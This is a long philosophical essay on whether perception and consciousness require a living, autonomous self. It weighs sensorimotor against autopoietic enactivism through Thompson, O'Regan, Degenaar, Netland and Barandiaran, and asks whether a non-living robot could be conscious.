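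It is less clear whether being alive is necessary for a basic mind. Hutto and Myin's examples of basic minds are living things, but they explain a response's target in terms of selection and past interaction, not metabolism. This leaves open whether artificial selection or learning could give a machine the right kind of history.

Even a machine with the right history might feel nothing, because ur-intentionality concerns what a response targets, and a response can have a target without any accompanying experience. Froese says Hutto and Myin hold that experience may depend on a narrower basis than the rest of basic cognition, perhaps on neural activity alone.

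## Whether sensorimotor theory leaves out the subject who perceives

Hutto wanted to remove knowledge from sensorimotor theory. In his 2005 paper, Thompson kept the knowledge and asked who has it. If a person sees a tomato by exercising mastery of how its appearance changes, someone must have that mastery. O'Regan and Noë had said much more about what perceivers master than about what makes something a perceiver. Thompson argued that the autopoietic strand of enactivism could explain the latter.

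### From mastery to a master

His argument has four premises:

1. To perceive is to exercise mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, which is a kind of practical knowledge.
2. Knowledge has to belong to a knower, which must be an agent or self.
3. Only an autonomous system, whose processes depend on one another so as to form and sustain a unity, is an agent or self.
4. Sensorimotor theory contains no account of autonomy.

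Thompson concludes that the theory can't fully explain perception until it adds one.

Thompson applies the argument to the missile guidance system, which O'Regan and Noë had credited with mastery. He replies that this mastery exists only in an observer's description, because the system is not autonomous. A bacterium is autonomous, and Thompson thinks an animal's nervous system gives the animal a more complex form of the same autonomy by holding its body together as a single moving thing.

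O'Regan and Noë can hardly deny that mastery must belong to someone, because they accept that it makes sense only relative to a purpose. The guided missile in their example gets its purpose from its designers, so it is fair to ask whose purposes a perceiver serves. Someone who agrees with Hutto could say that perceivers respond reliably without knowing anything, so there is no knowledge that needs a knower. But a response can be a mistake only by some standard, and we would still have to ask whose standard it is.

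A sensorimotor theorist could instead accept every premise and still resist the conclusion that autonomy is part of perceiving. Tennis requires players, and players have to digest food, but a theory of tennis can leave out digestion. Netland (2022), in *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of perception*, answers that tennis players exist before the match, whereas on the enactive view a perceiver comes into being as a perceiver through its dealings with its surroundings, so there is no perceiver apart from the perceiving. Netland admits that this answer presupposes the view that needs defending. Like Thompson, he therefore looks for support in what perceiving is like for the perceiver.

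### Awareness of oneself without looking at oneself

When someone picks up a cup of hot tea, they attend to the cup. They also feel the heat in their fingers, without having to work out whose fingers are hot. Phenomenologists call this prereflective self-awareness, the awareness people have of themselves in perceiving and acting before they attend to themselves. Thompson says the feeling of grasping comes with an intrinsic "mineness".

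He distinguishes prereflective self-awareness from two other ways in which the body contributes to experience. The *body image* is the body as an object of attention, as when someone looks at their hand or reflection. People can be mistaken about it, for example when they fail to recognise their own reflection in a shop window. The *body schema* is the set of unconscious processes that organise movement, such as those that shape the hand to fit the handle of the cup. Prereflective self-awareness differs from the schema because it is conscious, and from the image because the body is not its object.

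Touch is the clearest example. When a person's right hand touches their left, the left hand at first feels like an object, but it can then begin to feel the right hand. Merleau-Ponty observed that the hands can alternate between touching and being touched, but neither does both at once.

Thompson's argument about vision relies on perspective. A bottle on a table appears from a certain angle, and within reach or beyond it, and it can appear this way only to someone whose body is in a particular place. Following Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, Thompson holds that perceivers are aware of their own body mainly through a practical sense that they can move, and seldom by observing it.

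In a 2002 paper, Myin and O'Regan had tried to explain the subjectivity of experience without any of this. They listed four qualities that sensory experience seems to have. It feels like something going on, it imposes itself on the perceiver, it is hard to put into words, and it is always somebody's. They explained the first two by bodiliness and grabbiness, which O'Regan, Myin and Noë call corporality and alerting capacity in *Sensory consciousness explained* (2005). Myin and O'Regan said experience is always somebody's because a perceiver devotes all their capacities to the thing they perceive, which makes it *for* them.

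Thompson accepts this as an account of how a red carpet becomes available to someone looking at it, but denies that it explains why they experience the seeing as their own. He also points out that the other qualities already involve a subject, since Myin and O'Regan describe the feeling of something going on as the feeling that it is happening "to me".

Myin and O'Regan could say that people are merely ready to notice their own seeing. Thompson asks whether this readiness feels like anything. If it doesn't, it is an unconscious disposition, and it is hard to see how it explains an awareness people have now. If it does, the theory has to explain that feeling too.

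The dispute partly concerns attention. Ned Block imagined someone deep in conversation who suddenly notices a drill that has been rattling outside. O'Regan and Noë say that this person didn't hear the drill until they noticed it. Thompson says they heard it in the background, where it affected them more or less strongly until it drew their attention. He adds that they could have made use of the sound before they noticed it, and cites the philosopher Jennifer Church's suggestion that it might already have made them speak louder. If Thompson is right, people can be conscious of something without attending to it, and they could be aware of themselves in this way too. But the example can't settle the dispute, because someone who notices a noise and feels they have been hearing it for a while may be wrong.

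### Building a self out of skills

O'Regan gives an account of the self in his 2011 book, where he treats it as a set of cognitive and social capacities that a machine could in principle acquire. A robot could start by learning which changes in its sensors reliably follow its own commands, and so distinguish its body from its surroundings. A more sophisticated system could know things about itself, such as what it wants, and know that it knows them. People also learn from others to speak of themselves as an "I" with a character and a past, and O'Regan regards this self as a social construction.

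These capacities would explain how a system can think about itself, but prereflective self-awareness is supposed to come before such thinking. Nobody needs a story about who they are to feel the heat of the cup as their own. O'Regan could insist that nothing feels like anything without a self of his kind. He would then have to say that a newborn feels pain only to the extent that it has some of these capacities, which many people would find hard to believe.

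According to Degenaar and O'Regan, Julian Kiverstein (2007) suggested that a first-person point of view, in which things appear to a subject, depends on sensorimotor know-how, and that this know-how need not depend on the biological material of living things. The suggestion uses Thompson's own point about perspective. If seeing a bottle involves a grasp of how it would look from further left, it already involves some grasp of where the viewer is and what the viewer can do. The blog post *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* describes a related argument by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who holds that perception represents the perceiver as well as the objects around them, because it informs them about their perspective and what they can do.

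A security camera also has a perspective, and the picture it produces depends on where it hangs. The camera lacks the know-how Kiverstein describes, because it has no grasp of how the picture would change if it moved. But a robot could use such a grasp to navigate, and a critic could still ask whether the view was a view *for* the robot. Kiverstein's proposal is therefore better at explaining why a subject's experience has a point of view than at showing that a system with the right skills is a subject.

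### Seeing red without experiencing oneself

Degenaar and O'Regan question whether a theory of perception needs to explain self-awareness. They want to understand the experience of colours, which they distinguish from the experience of being the bodily subject who sees them. They see no reason to think that experiencing the world generally requires experiencing the body.

Netland objects that "experience of the body" suggests looking at or attending to the body, whereas prereflective self-awareness is the sense of being a body that perceives. He says that to reject this idea, Degenaar and O'Regan must either offer a better description of experience or explain why such descriptions should not matter in cognitive science, but they do neither explicitly.

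Netland is right that they argue against the wrong target, but their doubt also applies to the right one. The most readily persuasive examples of self-awareness come from touch, where the fingers do feel hot or pressed. Someone looking at a clear evening sky may have no comparable feeling in their eyes. Thompson finds it hard to make sense of a conscious perception that the perceiver doesn't experience having. But a person can consciously see the sky without being conscious of seeing it, unless "consciously see" already means both.

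A phenomenologist can reply that self-awareness is just the way any experience belongs to someone, not a second experience on top of it. This makes the claim much easier to accept but also weaker, because a perceiver who is self-aware in this minimal sense need not have any feeling of being a living body. To connect self-awareness to the body, Thompson and Netland need the richer self-awareness found in touch, and it is doubtful that all perception has it.

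### A perceiver with nothing at stake

A second criticism of the sensorimotor theory concerns motivation. Bower and Gallagher, in *Bodily affects as prenoetic elements in enactive perception* (2013), argue that knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies gives a perceiver the "how" of perception but not its "why". Knowing how the sight of a bottle would change if they walked round it gives a person no reason to walk round it, or to look at it at all. They say that someone who perceived only in light of contingencies would perceive almost impersonally, as anyone with the same skills would.

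Bower and Gallagher call the missing element *affect*, by which they mean a bodily pull towards or away from things that a person may or may not consciously feel. In their example, a viewer bored by a film fidgets, sighs or tightens their grip on the remote control before deciding to do anything, and may not notice doing so. The viewer in the next seat may be enjoying the same film. Bower and Gallagher also cite experiments in which people saw pictures of frightened faces at different points in the heartbeat. People recognised the fearful faces more easily, and judged them more fearful, when the heart was contracting.

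The heartbeat experiment shows that the state of the body influences perception, but a sensorimotor theorist can treat that state as an enabling condition, like the floodlights at a night match. In *The embodied phenomenology of phenomenology*, Gallagher and Aguda (2015) make the stronger claim that bodily affects such as hunger, fatigue and pain partly *constitute* what it is like to perceive something. If so, these affects are part of perceptual consciousness, which Degenaar and O'Regan define in a way that excludes them.

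Other critics have focused on O'Regan. Paine (2014), in *Heideggerian credentials?*, approves of much in O'Regan's approach but says that it leaves out any role for emotion, and that to feel, a robot would need more than the sense of self he describes. Scarinzi (2014), in *How enactive is the dynamic sensorimotor account of raw feel?*, calls his theory only "semi-enactive". She thinks that it treats action as a mere instrument of perception and neglects the perceiver's emotionally aroused body.

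Degenaar and O'Regan respond that affect may already be present in the way a person perceives. They cite the experiment in which people counting passes in a basketball game failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. All of them could have seen the gorilla, but the task determined what stood out. People with the same perceptual skills can therefore perceive the same scene differently depending on their interests, which answers the objection that sensorimotor perception must be impersonal.

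The gorilla experiment shows that interests affect what people see, but the participants were interested in the passes only because they had agreed to count them. A program that tracked one team's shirts would also miss the gorilla, without being interested in anything. So selective perception is good evidence of concern in a creature already known to care about things, but it doesn't explain what caring is.

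Degenaar and O'Regan also suggest that affect lies partly in tendencies to act. A thirsty person who sees a glass of water feels drawn to drink it. When we see that a friend is sad, we are inclined to comfort them, and this inclination may be part of how we experience their sadness. Degenaar and O'Regan acknowledge that this goes well beyond the core of the theory, since nobody who sees a straight line feels inclined to run their eyes along it.

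Netland replies that the tendency itself needs explaining. People are inclined to comfort a friend because the friend's sadness moves them, so the inclination can't explain why they are moved. Degenaar and O'Regan could answer that they are describing what being moved consists in, and that its cause is something else, perhaps years of friendship. But then two people with the same tendency should be moved in the same way, which seems false. A tired nurse may comfort every sad patient out of habit and feel little, while a friend who does the same things may be very upset. Degenaar and O'Regan would need to find a finer difference in how the two perceive and act, and they say they have no worked-out theory of affect.

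It doesn't follow that all perception is affective. Netland argues that it is, because a perceiver always sees some things stand out against a background, and interests and concerns shape what stands out. A footballer sees the ball as a chance to score, while the grass stays in the background. But a sudden flash can stand out simply because it attracts the eye, even for someone who has no interest in it. O'Regan calls this grabbiness. Netland could reply that even a flash matters to a vulnerable creature. That would explain why animals have the reflex, but people can see the flash without experiencing it as a threat.

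### Whether concern is visible in behaviour

Degenaar and O'Regan also have a more general reason to distrust their opponents' appeal to organisation, which they draw from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that an inner process needs outer criteria. People learn to use words like "see" by watching what others do, without needing to know anything about metabolism. A theory on which perceiving depended on metabolism would therefore not fit what people mean by such words.

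One answer would be that people also learned the word "Venus" by looking at a bright point in the evening sky, which didn't tell them that Venus is a planet. Netland considers this answer but doesn't rely on it. He agrees that a theory of perception should start from behaviour, since a hidden process in the brain would no longer be recognisable as perceiving. But he argues that behaviour reveals more than skill. When people watch someone else perceive, they see a creature for whom things matter, such as a child who reaches for a toy or flinches from a dog. He also says phenomenology differs from private introspection because it looks for structures of experience that people share and can correct one another about.

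This is a good reply to the charge that phenomenologists have abandoned outer criteria, but it also helps sensorimotor theorists. Degenaar and O'Regan already include both perceptual capacities and their behavioural expressions in their account. If concern shows in the way a child reaches for a toy, they can include it without mentioning autonomy. Netland needs behaviour to reveal something about how the child is organised, which is harder to observe. He accepts Di Paolo's warning that an artificial system might imitate meaningful action without acting meaningfully. But he also says that a system whose behaviour consistently showed the structure of perception over a long time would meet the behavioural criteria for adaptive autonomy. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a system that merely imitated well might do so for years.

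### Whether a self has to be autonomous

Sensorimotor theorists can grant that mastery belongs to someone, that experience is always somebody's, and that perceivers usually care about what they perceive. The dispute is mainly over whether only an autonomous system can be an agent or self.

Degenaar and O'Regan accept that perceivers may have to be autonomous in some sense. They propose a weaker sense, in which a system's behaviour follows systematic patterns that depend on the system and not only on its present surroundings. They contrast this with Di Paolo and Hiroyuki Iizuka's requirement that a system build itself at some level of its identity to generate its own laws. Degenaar and O'Regan suggest that an aim can be a system's own even if evolution or a designer put it there. This is plausible for human beings, who didn't choose to want food or company.

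Degenaar and O'Regan add two cases. The first is Donald Davidson's "swampman", a creature exactly like a living person that comes into existence by accident. They think its experiences would be as vivid as anyone's, although it had no past in which to create itself. In the second, a drug stops an animal from developing new perceptual abilities, and they see no reason to conclude that it stops experiencing. Neither case counts against Thompson's premise, because his definition concerns a system's present organisation. The swampman's cells and nervous system would sustain one another from the first moment, and the drugged animal would still maintain itself.

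The weaker kind of autonomy seems too easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner may head for the dirt when its battery is full and for the charger when it is low. Its behaviour is systematic, and the room alone doesn't determine it, but few people would call it a self. Degenaar and O'Regan allow for further conditions but don't say which would make such a machine a subject.

Thompson links selfhood to autonomy largely by definition, supported by the example of the cell. Even if he is right, autonomy would not explain why experience has "mineness". He says that an account of agency gives only part of the explanation, and by 2022 he accepted that a bacterium could make sense of its world without feeling anything.

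Netland tries to connect perception and self-maintenance through Husserl's account of time. To hear a melody as one thing, a listener has to retain the notes that have just sounded and anticipate the next ones. Netland holds that affect drives this anticipation, because the perceiver's possible futures matter to them, and he finds the same pattern in an adaptive system that acts to preserve itself. The two are similar, but listeners can expect the next note without feeling that their existence is at stake, so the structure of hearing doesn't show that listeners have to be self-maintaining systems.

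Netland also corrects Degenaar and O'Regan by pointing out that the view he defends doesn't require metabolism for perception, only some form of adaptive autonomy. He follows Di Paolo and colleagues in finding one such form in networks of skills and habits. The way a smoker handles the packet, cigarette and lighter helps maintain their identity as a smoker but doesn't help them survive. This makes Thompson's premise easier to accept and brings it close to Kiverstein's proposal, since on both views the subject would then lie in an organised body of skills. The views would still differ over whether those skills have to sustain one another and would decay if they stopped doing so.

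## Whether a non-living robot could be conscious

If only an autonomous system can be a self, then a robot whose motors and circuits do not sustain one another perceives nothing, however skilled it is. O'Regan rejects this conclusion. He has argued since at least 2007 that a robot could feel without being alive, and has described in some detail what engineers would have to build into it.

### Washing dishes with a sponge

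O'Regan treats the quality of an experience and the perceiver's consciousness of that quality as separate problems. In *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness* (2014), he explains both with the example of a person washing dishes.

A sponge feels soft because it gives way when someone presses it. For O'Regan, softness is this law connecting pressing with what the fingers sense. The brain has to control the hand, but nobody will find the softness there. He concludes that a soft sponge could not feel hard to anyone, because feeling softness means dealing with something that yields.

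A robot hand can also press a sponge and detect that it is soft. O'Regan imagines a dishwashing robot that uses this softness to tell the sponge from the plates, and so wipes the plates with the sponge. He doesn't think we would call this robot conscious of the softness, since a person absorbed in a television programme can wash up just as competently without being conscious of it.

The robot would also have to know what it was doing. A message on its screen that it was checking for softness would not be enough, because the dishwashing program could produce the message automatically. The robot would have to attend to the softness while being able to attend instead to other things, such as the heat of the water, the sound of the television or the tiredness in its limbs. It would need thoughts about its situation, for example that there are more dishes than usual or that reading a book would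 be more pleasant. O'Regan calls this higher-order cognitive access.

People can have the same access to a fact whether they read it or perceive it, but reading that a sponge is soft doesn't feel like squeezing one. O'Regan attributes the difference to other facts that the person squeezing the sponge could notice. The softness comes through touch, not sight, and it changes as the fingers move. An insect in the sponge might brush against the fingers, and a hidden pin would grab the person's attention at once. These are three of his marks of felt perception. Paine reports that O'Regan had stopped treating the fourth, richness, as central because it also occurs in experience that isn't conscious.

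O'Regan claims that phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, is nothing more than potential "conscious access" to all these facts. This definition looks circular because it uses the word "conscious". If he means only higher-order access, the definition isn't circular, but it doesn't explain why access should feel like anything. O'Regan reports a similar complaint from Ned Block, that the appeal to access already assumes consciousness. He replies that higher-order access is what people normally mean by being conscious of something. That is good support for a claim about the word, but people developed the word to talk about one another and about animals, so its normal use may not settle whether a robot is conscious.

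### Why O'Regan requires cognitive access

Hutto and Myin recommended that O'Regan drop cognitive access and explain consciousness by sensorimotor contingencies alone. O'Regan is willing to describe cognitive access without inner representations, but he keeps it because otherwise far too many things would feel, including plants, digestive systems and thermostats, which all interact with their surroundings in lawful ways.

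O'Regan objects to using flexibility, complexity or an ability to learn as the test for consciousness, which might include the mouse but exclude the nematode worm *C. elegans*, with its fixed number of cells and well-defined nerve pathways. He replies that economies are also flexible and complex, and that nobody has said how much of either would be enough. He also rejects the idea that brain systems for emotion or arousal produce feeling, because that would leave unexplained why activity in those systems feels like anything.

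O'Regan denies that there is an "organismic" kind of feeling that creatures have without any cognitive access. He accepts the awkward consequence that newborn babies and many animals would feel pain less than adult humans do, if at all. He thinks people should look for other reasons when deciding on animal rights or whether to give babies anaesthetics.

On O'Regan's account of feeling in general, a capable enough robot could be more conscious than a baby. I think this is a strong objection to that account, but a weaker one against the position he defends with Degenaar, which concerns only perceptual consciousness and leaves out pain.

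### How much of the robot engineers could build

In *How to Build Consciousness into a Robot* (2007), O'Regan thought that engineers could already envisage building access into a robot, since it is a cognitive capacity that shows itself in behaviour. He cited research then under way on how a robot could discover what it controls, on joint attention, in which two agents attend to the same thing, and on how the robot dog AIBO learned its first words from people. He considered felt experience in a robot theoretically possible but still a long way off.

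Three years later he was more definite. Arrabales and O'Regan (2010), in *How to Make a Robot that Feels*, summarise a conference talk in which O'Regan explained the quality of experience by sensorimotor laws. Access and a self remained to be explained, and O'Regan thought computational processes available to artificial intelligence and robotics could explain both. A robot with enough of both should then have phenomenal consciousness. In *How to Build a Robot that is Conscious and Feels* (2012), he described access and the self as "undoubtedly very difficult" but not logically impossible to implement. By 2021, in the abstract for a talk at the research institute IDSIA, *Why machines will soon have phenomenal consciousness*, he saw no reason why machines should not be conscious "in the next decades".

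On this account, most of the remaining work is on the robot's thinking and its self, because robots have long been able to sense and move. Roboticists build models of the self, and Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, recommend these models for studying the human sense of self. A robot that learned to tell its own arm from someone else's would show that its mechanism is enough for that ability. It would show that the robot was on the way to having a self only if O'Regan is right that a self consists of such abilities.

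The robot wouldn't have to be moving to perceive. Raúl Arrabales asked O'Regan about patients with disorders of consciousness who could alter their brain activity at will without moving. O'Regan replied that a perceiver only needs to take it that certain movements *would* change the stimulation. He compared this to feeling at home on the sofa, which involves knowing how to get to the kitchen but doesn't require going there. He added that the patients must have experienced the effects of movement earlier in their lives. So a robot with its motors disabled could still see, provided it had once learned how its movements change the stimulation.

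O'Regan suspects that many people resist this view out of fear, because they want feeling to remain the last thing that separates them from machines, just as people once disliked the idea that life might be a chemical process. Their motives don't affect whether they are right. He also points out that biologists explained life by explaining what organisms do, without discovering a vital spirit. The comparison is helpful for access and the self, which are also things a system does, but it begs the question about feeling, because O'Regan's critics doubt that feeling is something a system does.

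### Maye and Engel's learning robots

In *The Sensorimotor Account of Sensory Consciousness* (2016), Maye and Engel observe that people distinguish several types and levels of consciousness and disagree about what cognition is, which complicates any discussion of conscious machines. They therefore start with a family of robot experiments to invite readers to think about consciousness in artificial agents.

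The robots use a computational model of sensorimotor contingencies. The controller learns how probable each sensor reading is, given what the robot is doing and what has just happened to it:

P(next reading | present action, recent actions and readings)

A hypothetical example shows why the recent past matters. A robot with one bump sensor is in a room that contains walls and balls. It drives forward, bumps into something, and drives forward again. In 50 such trials, the sensor registers a second bump 25 times, so the probability of a second bump is 0.5. The robot can't infer anything from this probability about what it has hit.

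Now suppose the robot drives forward a third time. After two bumps in a row, it registers another bump in 24 cases out of 25, a probability of 0.96, because it is usually pushing against a wall. After a bump followed by no bump, it registers another in only 5 out of 25, or 0.2, because a ball has usually rolled away. The controller can now distinguish walls from balls by what happens when the robot pushes them, although nobody has given it a description of either. It can also use these probabilities to choose its next action, such as backing away from a wall to avoid damaging its bumper.

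Degenaar and O'Regan cite earlier work by Maye and Engel on how long contingencies take to appear. Some show up immediately after a movement, as when an image shifts because the eye has turned. Others appear only when a perceiver explores an object for some time, as the robot does with the wall.

A robot of this kind improves on the missile guidance system by acquiring its mastery through its own activity. For O'Regan, that mastery would still account only for the quality of an experience. Knowing that a third bump has a probability of 0.96 doesn't give the robot any awareness that it could be attending to something else. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a machine can learn sensorimotor contingencies, but they don't bear on whether learning them is enough for feeling.

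### Degenaar and O'Regan's two kinds of enactivism

To decide whether a better robot could be conscious, Degenaar and O'Regan define two mutually exclusive positions. *Sensorimotor enactivists* hold that perceptual interactions and the behaviour that expresses them are all we need to understand perceptual consciousness. On this view, the processes of life matter only to the extent that they affect perceptual capacities or their expression. *Autopoietic enactivists* hold that conscious experience has a necessary and constitutive relation to self-production or to background capacities associated with it. On their view, nothing that lacks autopoiesis is a conscious perceiver.

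Degenaar and O'Regan use a stone bridge to explain what "constitutive" means. Builders may be unable to put up a certain kind of bridge without a scaffold, but the scaffold is not part of what makes it that kind of bridge. Living organisation might likewise be indispensable for developing perceptual capacities without being part of perceptual consciousness. Unlike a scaffold, which builders can remove afterwards, metabolism must continue for an animal to stay alive. But something can be needed all the time and still only enable, as floodlights enable a night match without being part of the game.

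They also distinguish their question from one about materials. Both sides agree that living tissue carries out all perceiving in humans, but they disagree about whether an account of what perceptual consciousness is must mention self-production.

Both sides deny that the missile guidance system is conscious, Thompson because it isn't autonomous, and Degenaar and O'Regan because it has too few perceptual capacities and too few ways of expressing them. Degenaar and O'Regan compare consciousness with intelligence. Nobody calls a machine intelligent if it can do only one thing, but it may become intelligent just by gaining a wide range of abilities and using them flexibly, without any special extra ability. Perhaps the same is true of consciousness.

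Noë doesn't clearly hold either position. In *Action in Perception* he speculated that living beings, just by being alive, have the kind of unity needed to keep track of sensorimotor patterns, and that a robot seems to lack it. But he didn't want to restrict consciousness to living things in advance, and he wrote that primitive awareness becomes more plausible as a system's sensorimotor repertoire becomes more complex. Degenaar and O'Regan suggest that the unity Noë describes could lie in the perceptual capacities themselves.

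Treating sensorimotor enactivism as the default because it assumes less is a reasonable way to organise the debate, but it doesn't give Degenaar and O'Regan much of an advantage. O'Regan rejected Hutto and Myin's leaner account because, without a requirement for cognitive access, it would imply that a thermostat feels. Thompson requires autonomy partly to exclude the missile. Both add a condition to keep simple devices from qualifying as conscious, and we can't tell who added the right one from the number of conditions in each account.

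### A living missile and a battery-powered robot

Degenaar and O'Regan complain that people usually compare a very limited machine with a very capable animal. To make the comparison fairer, they imagine a living thing with few skills and a machine with many.

Degenaar and O'Regan imagine a living thing, perhaps a bacterium, with a basic metabolism and the sensorimotor capacities of a guided missile. Its skills and metabolism depend on each other, because it gets nutrients only when it guides the missile successfully. In their view, autopoietic enactivists would have to call it conscious. They themselves see no reason to, because nothing in its behaviour could distinguish conscious from unconscious perception.

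This case is weaker than they suggest. By their own definition, autopoietic enactivists hold that living organisation is *necessary* for perceptual consciousness, which doesn't imply that it is sufficient. Thompson accepts that a bacterium could make sense of its surroundings without feeling anything, so he could say the same of the living missile. An enactivist could also hold that consciousness requires both living organisation and a wide range of perceptual capacities.

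The machine is a more serious challenge. It walks, talks, responds to people's emotions and shows signs of having its own. It reflects on its experiences, or apparent experiences, and even writes papers about the mystery of its consciousness. Observers can distinguish its conscious responses from its unconscious ones by the same behavioural signs they use with people. But it runs on batteries and doesn't produce or repair its own parts, so it eventually wears out. Sensorimotor enactivists would call this machine conscious, but autopoietic enactivists would have to deny it.

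Such a denial conflicts with Degenaar and O'Regan's point that people learn words like "see" without knowing anything about metabolism. If the denial were right, watching the robot pick the ripe tomato and explain why would not be enough to decide whether it could see the tomato. Someone would also have to find out whether it eats, or how else it gets what it needs to maintain itself.

Degenaar and O'Regan object that eating seems irrelevant to seeing. They admit that people can observe eating, so they don't accuse autopoietic enactivists of relying on a hidden inner ingredient. An autopoietic enactivist will answer that eating is relevant because it is a sign that things matter to the perceiver, which leads back to the dispute about concern.

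### Zombies and the living dead

Degenaar and O'Regan restate the choice in what they call "b-movie style". Their *zombies* exercise all the behavioural and sensing capacities of a human being but have no conscious experience. They differ from the philosopher David Chalmers's zombies, which are physically identical to conscious people but lack experience, an idea enactivists generally reject. The *living dead* also exercise all the human capacities but lack the self-producing organisation of living things. The battery-powered robot would be one of the living dead.

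Sensorimotor enactivists hold that zombies in this sense are incoherent, because being a conscious perceiver consists in having all those capacities. For them, whether there could be living dead is a question for engineers and scientists. But autopoietic enactivists who accept that the living dead are possible must accept that zombies are too, since the living dead would have every human capacity and, on their view, no experience. To rule out zombies, they have to deny that anything without living organisation could acquire the full range of capacities.

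There are some reasons to deny that a non-living robot could be conscious. On Di Paolo and Iizuka's view, a system that doesn't build itself at some level is "condemned to follow an externally given design like a laid down railtrack". Such a system might do well in situations its designers had foreseen but fail where a person would improvise. Paine describes a related difficulty, the frame problem, which she takes to be the question of how a system could pick out what is relevant to it from endless data. Following Hubert Dreyfus and Martin Heidegger, she argues that objects get their significance from the needs and interests of those who use them. Someone who wants to draw a line in the sand can see a hammer as a drawing tool. A robot with no needs would have no reason to see the hammer one way rather than another.

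These arguments show that a capable robot needs some source of relevance, but not that the source has to be metabolism. Designers can give a robot aims, and Degenaar and O'Regan point out that a non-autopoietic robot that had to survive in a hostile environment could have sensing capacities that helped it maintain itself. Di Paolo and Iizuka suggest that artificial autonomy may be possible without a fully autopoietic system. So at least some autopoietic enactivists would not insist that a robot must be an artificial cell, or anything like one, to have the full range of capacities.

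Even if the living dead were impossible, it wouldn't follow that life is constitutive of perceptual consciousness. Life might be necessary only because nothing else produces the right capacities, in which case it would be like the scaffold. Autopoietic enactivists can therefore avoid the zombie problem by denying that the living dead are possible, but they need a further argument for their own view. Thompson thinks this argument comes from experience. He replaces the usual question of how a brain could produce feelings with the "body-body problem" of how one's body as one lives it relates to the organism that one is. A non-living robot isn't an organism, so it lacks one side of that relation. Degenaar and O'Regan's doubt about whether a theory of perception has to explain bodily self-awareness applies here too.

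### What evidence could separate the two views

Suppose engineers spend a century building robots that produce none of their own parts, and all of them remain clumsy outside the situations they were trained for. Autopoietic enactivists would expect this, but sensorimotor enactivists could easily accept it by saying that living organisation supports perceptual capacities.

Building the battery-powered robot would make more of a difference than failing to build it, because autopoietic enactivists could no longer say that such a robot was impossible. They would have to either give up their view and accept that the robot was conscious, or accept that it had every human capacity but felt nothing. Some would choose the second option, arguing that the robot only seemed to have mastery. More observations of its skill would not change their minds, because they already accept that it behaves like a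 conscious being.

The robot's own testimony wouldn't help much either. *The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness* includes a 2025 conversation in which someone asked a Google language model whether it could see or hear. The model's reply was that it had no sensors such as cameras or microphones but could infer from text what goes on in the world. The reply describes its equipment accurately, but a model trained on human writing could produce fluent claims about its experiences whether or not it had any. A language model also falls well short of the living dead, because it has none of the sensing and moving that Degenaar and O'Regan require.

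Another difficulty with experiments on people is that all the subjects are alive, so researchers cannot remove metabolism and see whether experience remains. They can change someone's bodily state, for example by making them hungry or tired, and ask whether a colour looks different. But if the person says it does, the answer itself expresses a perceptual capacity, and sensorimotor enactivists can attribute the change to a difference in how the person is perceiving.

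Suppose that people's reports of how vivid a colour looked kept changing with the state of their bodies, while careful tests found no change in how they moved their eyes, told shades apart or directed their attention. This would cast some doubt on the claim that perceptual interactions are enough to understand perceptual consciousness. The experiments on frightened faces and the heartbeat don't provide this kind of evidence, because the phase of the heartbeat also affected how well people recognised the faces. Even the colour result would show only that something in the body matters beyond perceptual skill, not that self-production does.

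Engineers could test the claim about capacities more directly. They could build two robots with the same sensors, motors and learning method, and make one of them responsible for keeping itself going, for example by finding energy and replacing worn parts. If that robot regularly learned to deal with new situations better than its twin, self-maintenance would be connected to flexible perception in some way. If both did equally well, there would be less reason to think the living dead impossible. Neither result would show whether either robot felt anything.

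In *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 draft, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel predicts that people will make thousands or millions of disputably conscious AI systems before they know whether any is conscious. The disagreement between O'Regan and the autopoietic enactivists gives one reason to expect this. People can use robots to find out whether the capacities depend on life, but to find out whether the robots are conscious, they would first have to agree on whether having the capacities is enough.

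## Whether a machine could be autonomous without metabolism

Autopoietic enactivists who deny that a battery-powered robot could see a tomato disagree about what the robot lacks. Some think it lacks a metabolism, while others think it lacks autonomy, which they believe a robot might acquire without a metabolism. Thompson's argument that mastery needs a master leaves open whether autonomy requires metabolism, because it requires a self whose processes sustain one another but doesn't require those processes to be chemical.

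The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran distinguishes monists, who recognise only one basic kind of autonomy, usually that of the living cell, from pluralists like himself, who think autonomy can also arise in behaviour or social life. His main example of monism is the work of Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker, who trace all norms to an organism's biological self-maintenance.

Di Paolo and Iizuka's *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour* (2008) is more tentative. It suggests, in a sentence that Degenaar and O'Regan quote, that there are ways of "modelling and maybe even instantiating" artificial autonomy without building a fully autopoietic system. The "maybe" is important because a model of autonomy need not itself be autonomous.

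### Aims that have nothing to do with survival

Barandiaran doubts that metabolism can account for everything that people care about. If a researcher artificially makes someone feel thirsty when their body already has enough water, the person reaches for a glass and means to drink, although drinking won't help them survive. Barandiaran argues that if every aim came from metabolism, this person would have no genuine intention to drink, which is at odds with experience. Metabolism also seems not to explain why people play backgammon or surf. A climber who takes a well-judged risk and dies has failed biologically, but need not have made any mistake as a climber. Conversely, breathing and temperature regulation keep people alive but are not obvious cases of cognition.

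A monist can reply that thirst exists because it usually leads animals to the water they need, and that people can care about backgammon only because they are living things that care about something. The examples show that the standards for an action can differ from the standards for staying alive, but not that something that had never been alive could have standards of its own. Barandiaran needs another source of norms to show that, and he finds it in habits.

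### How habits could form a self

Barandiaran defines a habit as a "self-sustaining pattern of sensorimotor coordination" that forms when a way of acting and the mechanism that produces it stabilise each other. Someone who always looks right before crossing the road strengthens the brain connections that make them look right the next time. If they moved to a country where cars drive on the other side, they would have to stop doing it, and the habit would gradually weaken. The habit therefore has something like a viability boundary, because it survives only if the person repeats it often enough, in surroundings that allow them to.

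Habits can also support one another. A person who buys vegetables at the market every Saturday cooks during the week, and because they cook, they go back to the market. If the market closed, they might eventually lose both habits. Other habits compete, as when watching television in the evening replaces a walk. Barandiaran takes from the psychologist William James the idea that an animal is a bundle of habits. He thinks that an agent exists at the level of habits once keeping the bundle together becomes the main principle by which the animal regulates its behaviour. Anything that threatens its ability to go on behaving coherently is bad for such an agent. Distorting glasses, for example, would disrupt reading, reaching and walking all at once.

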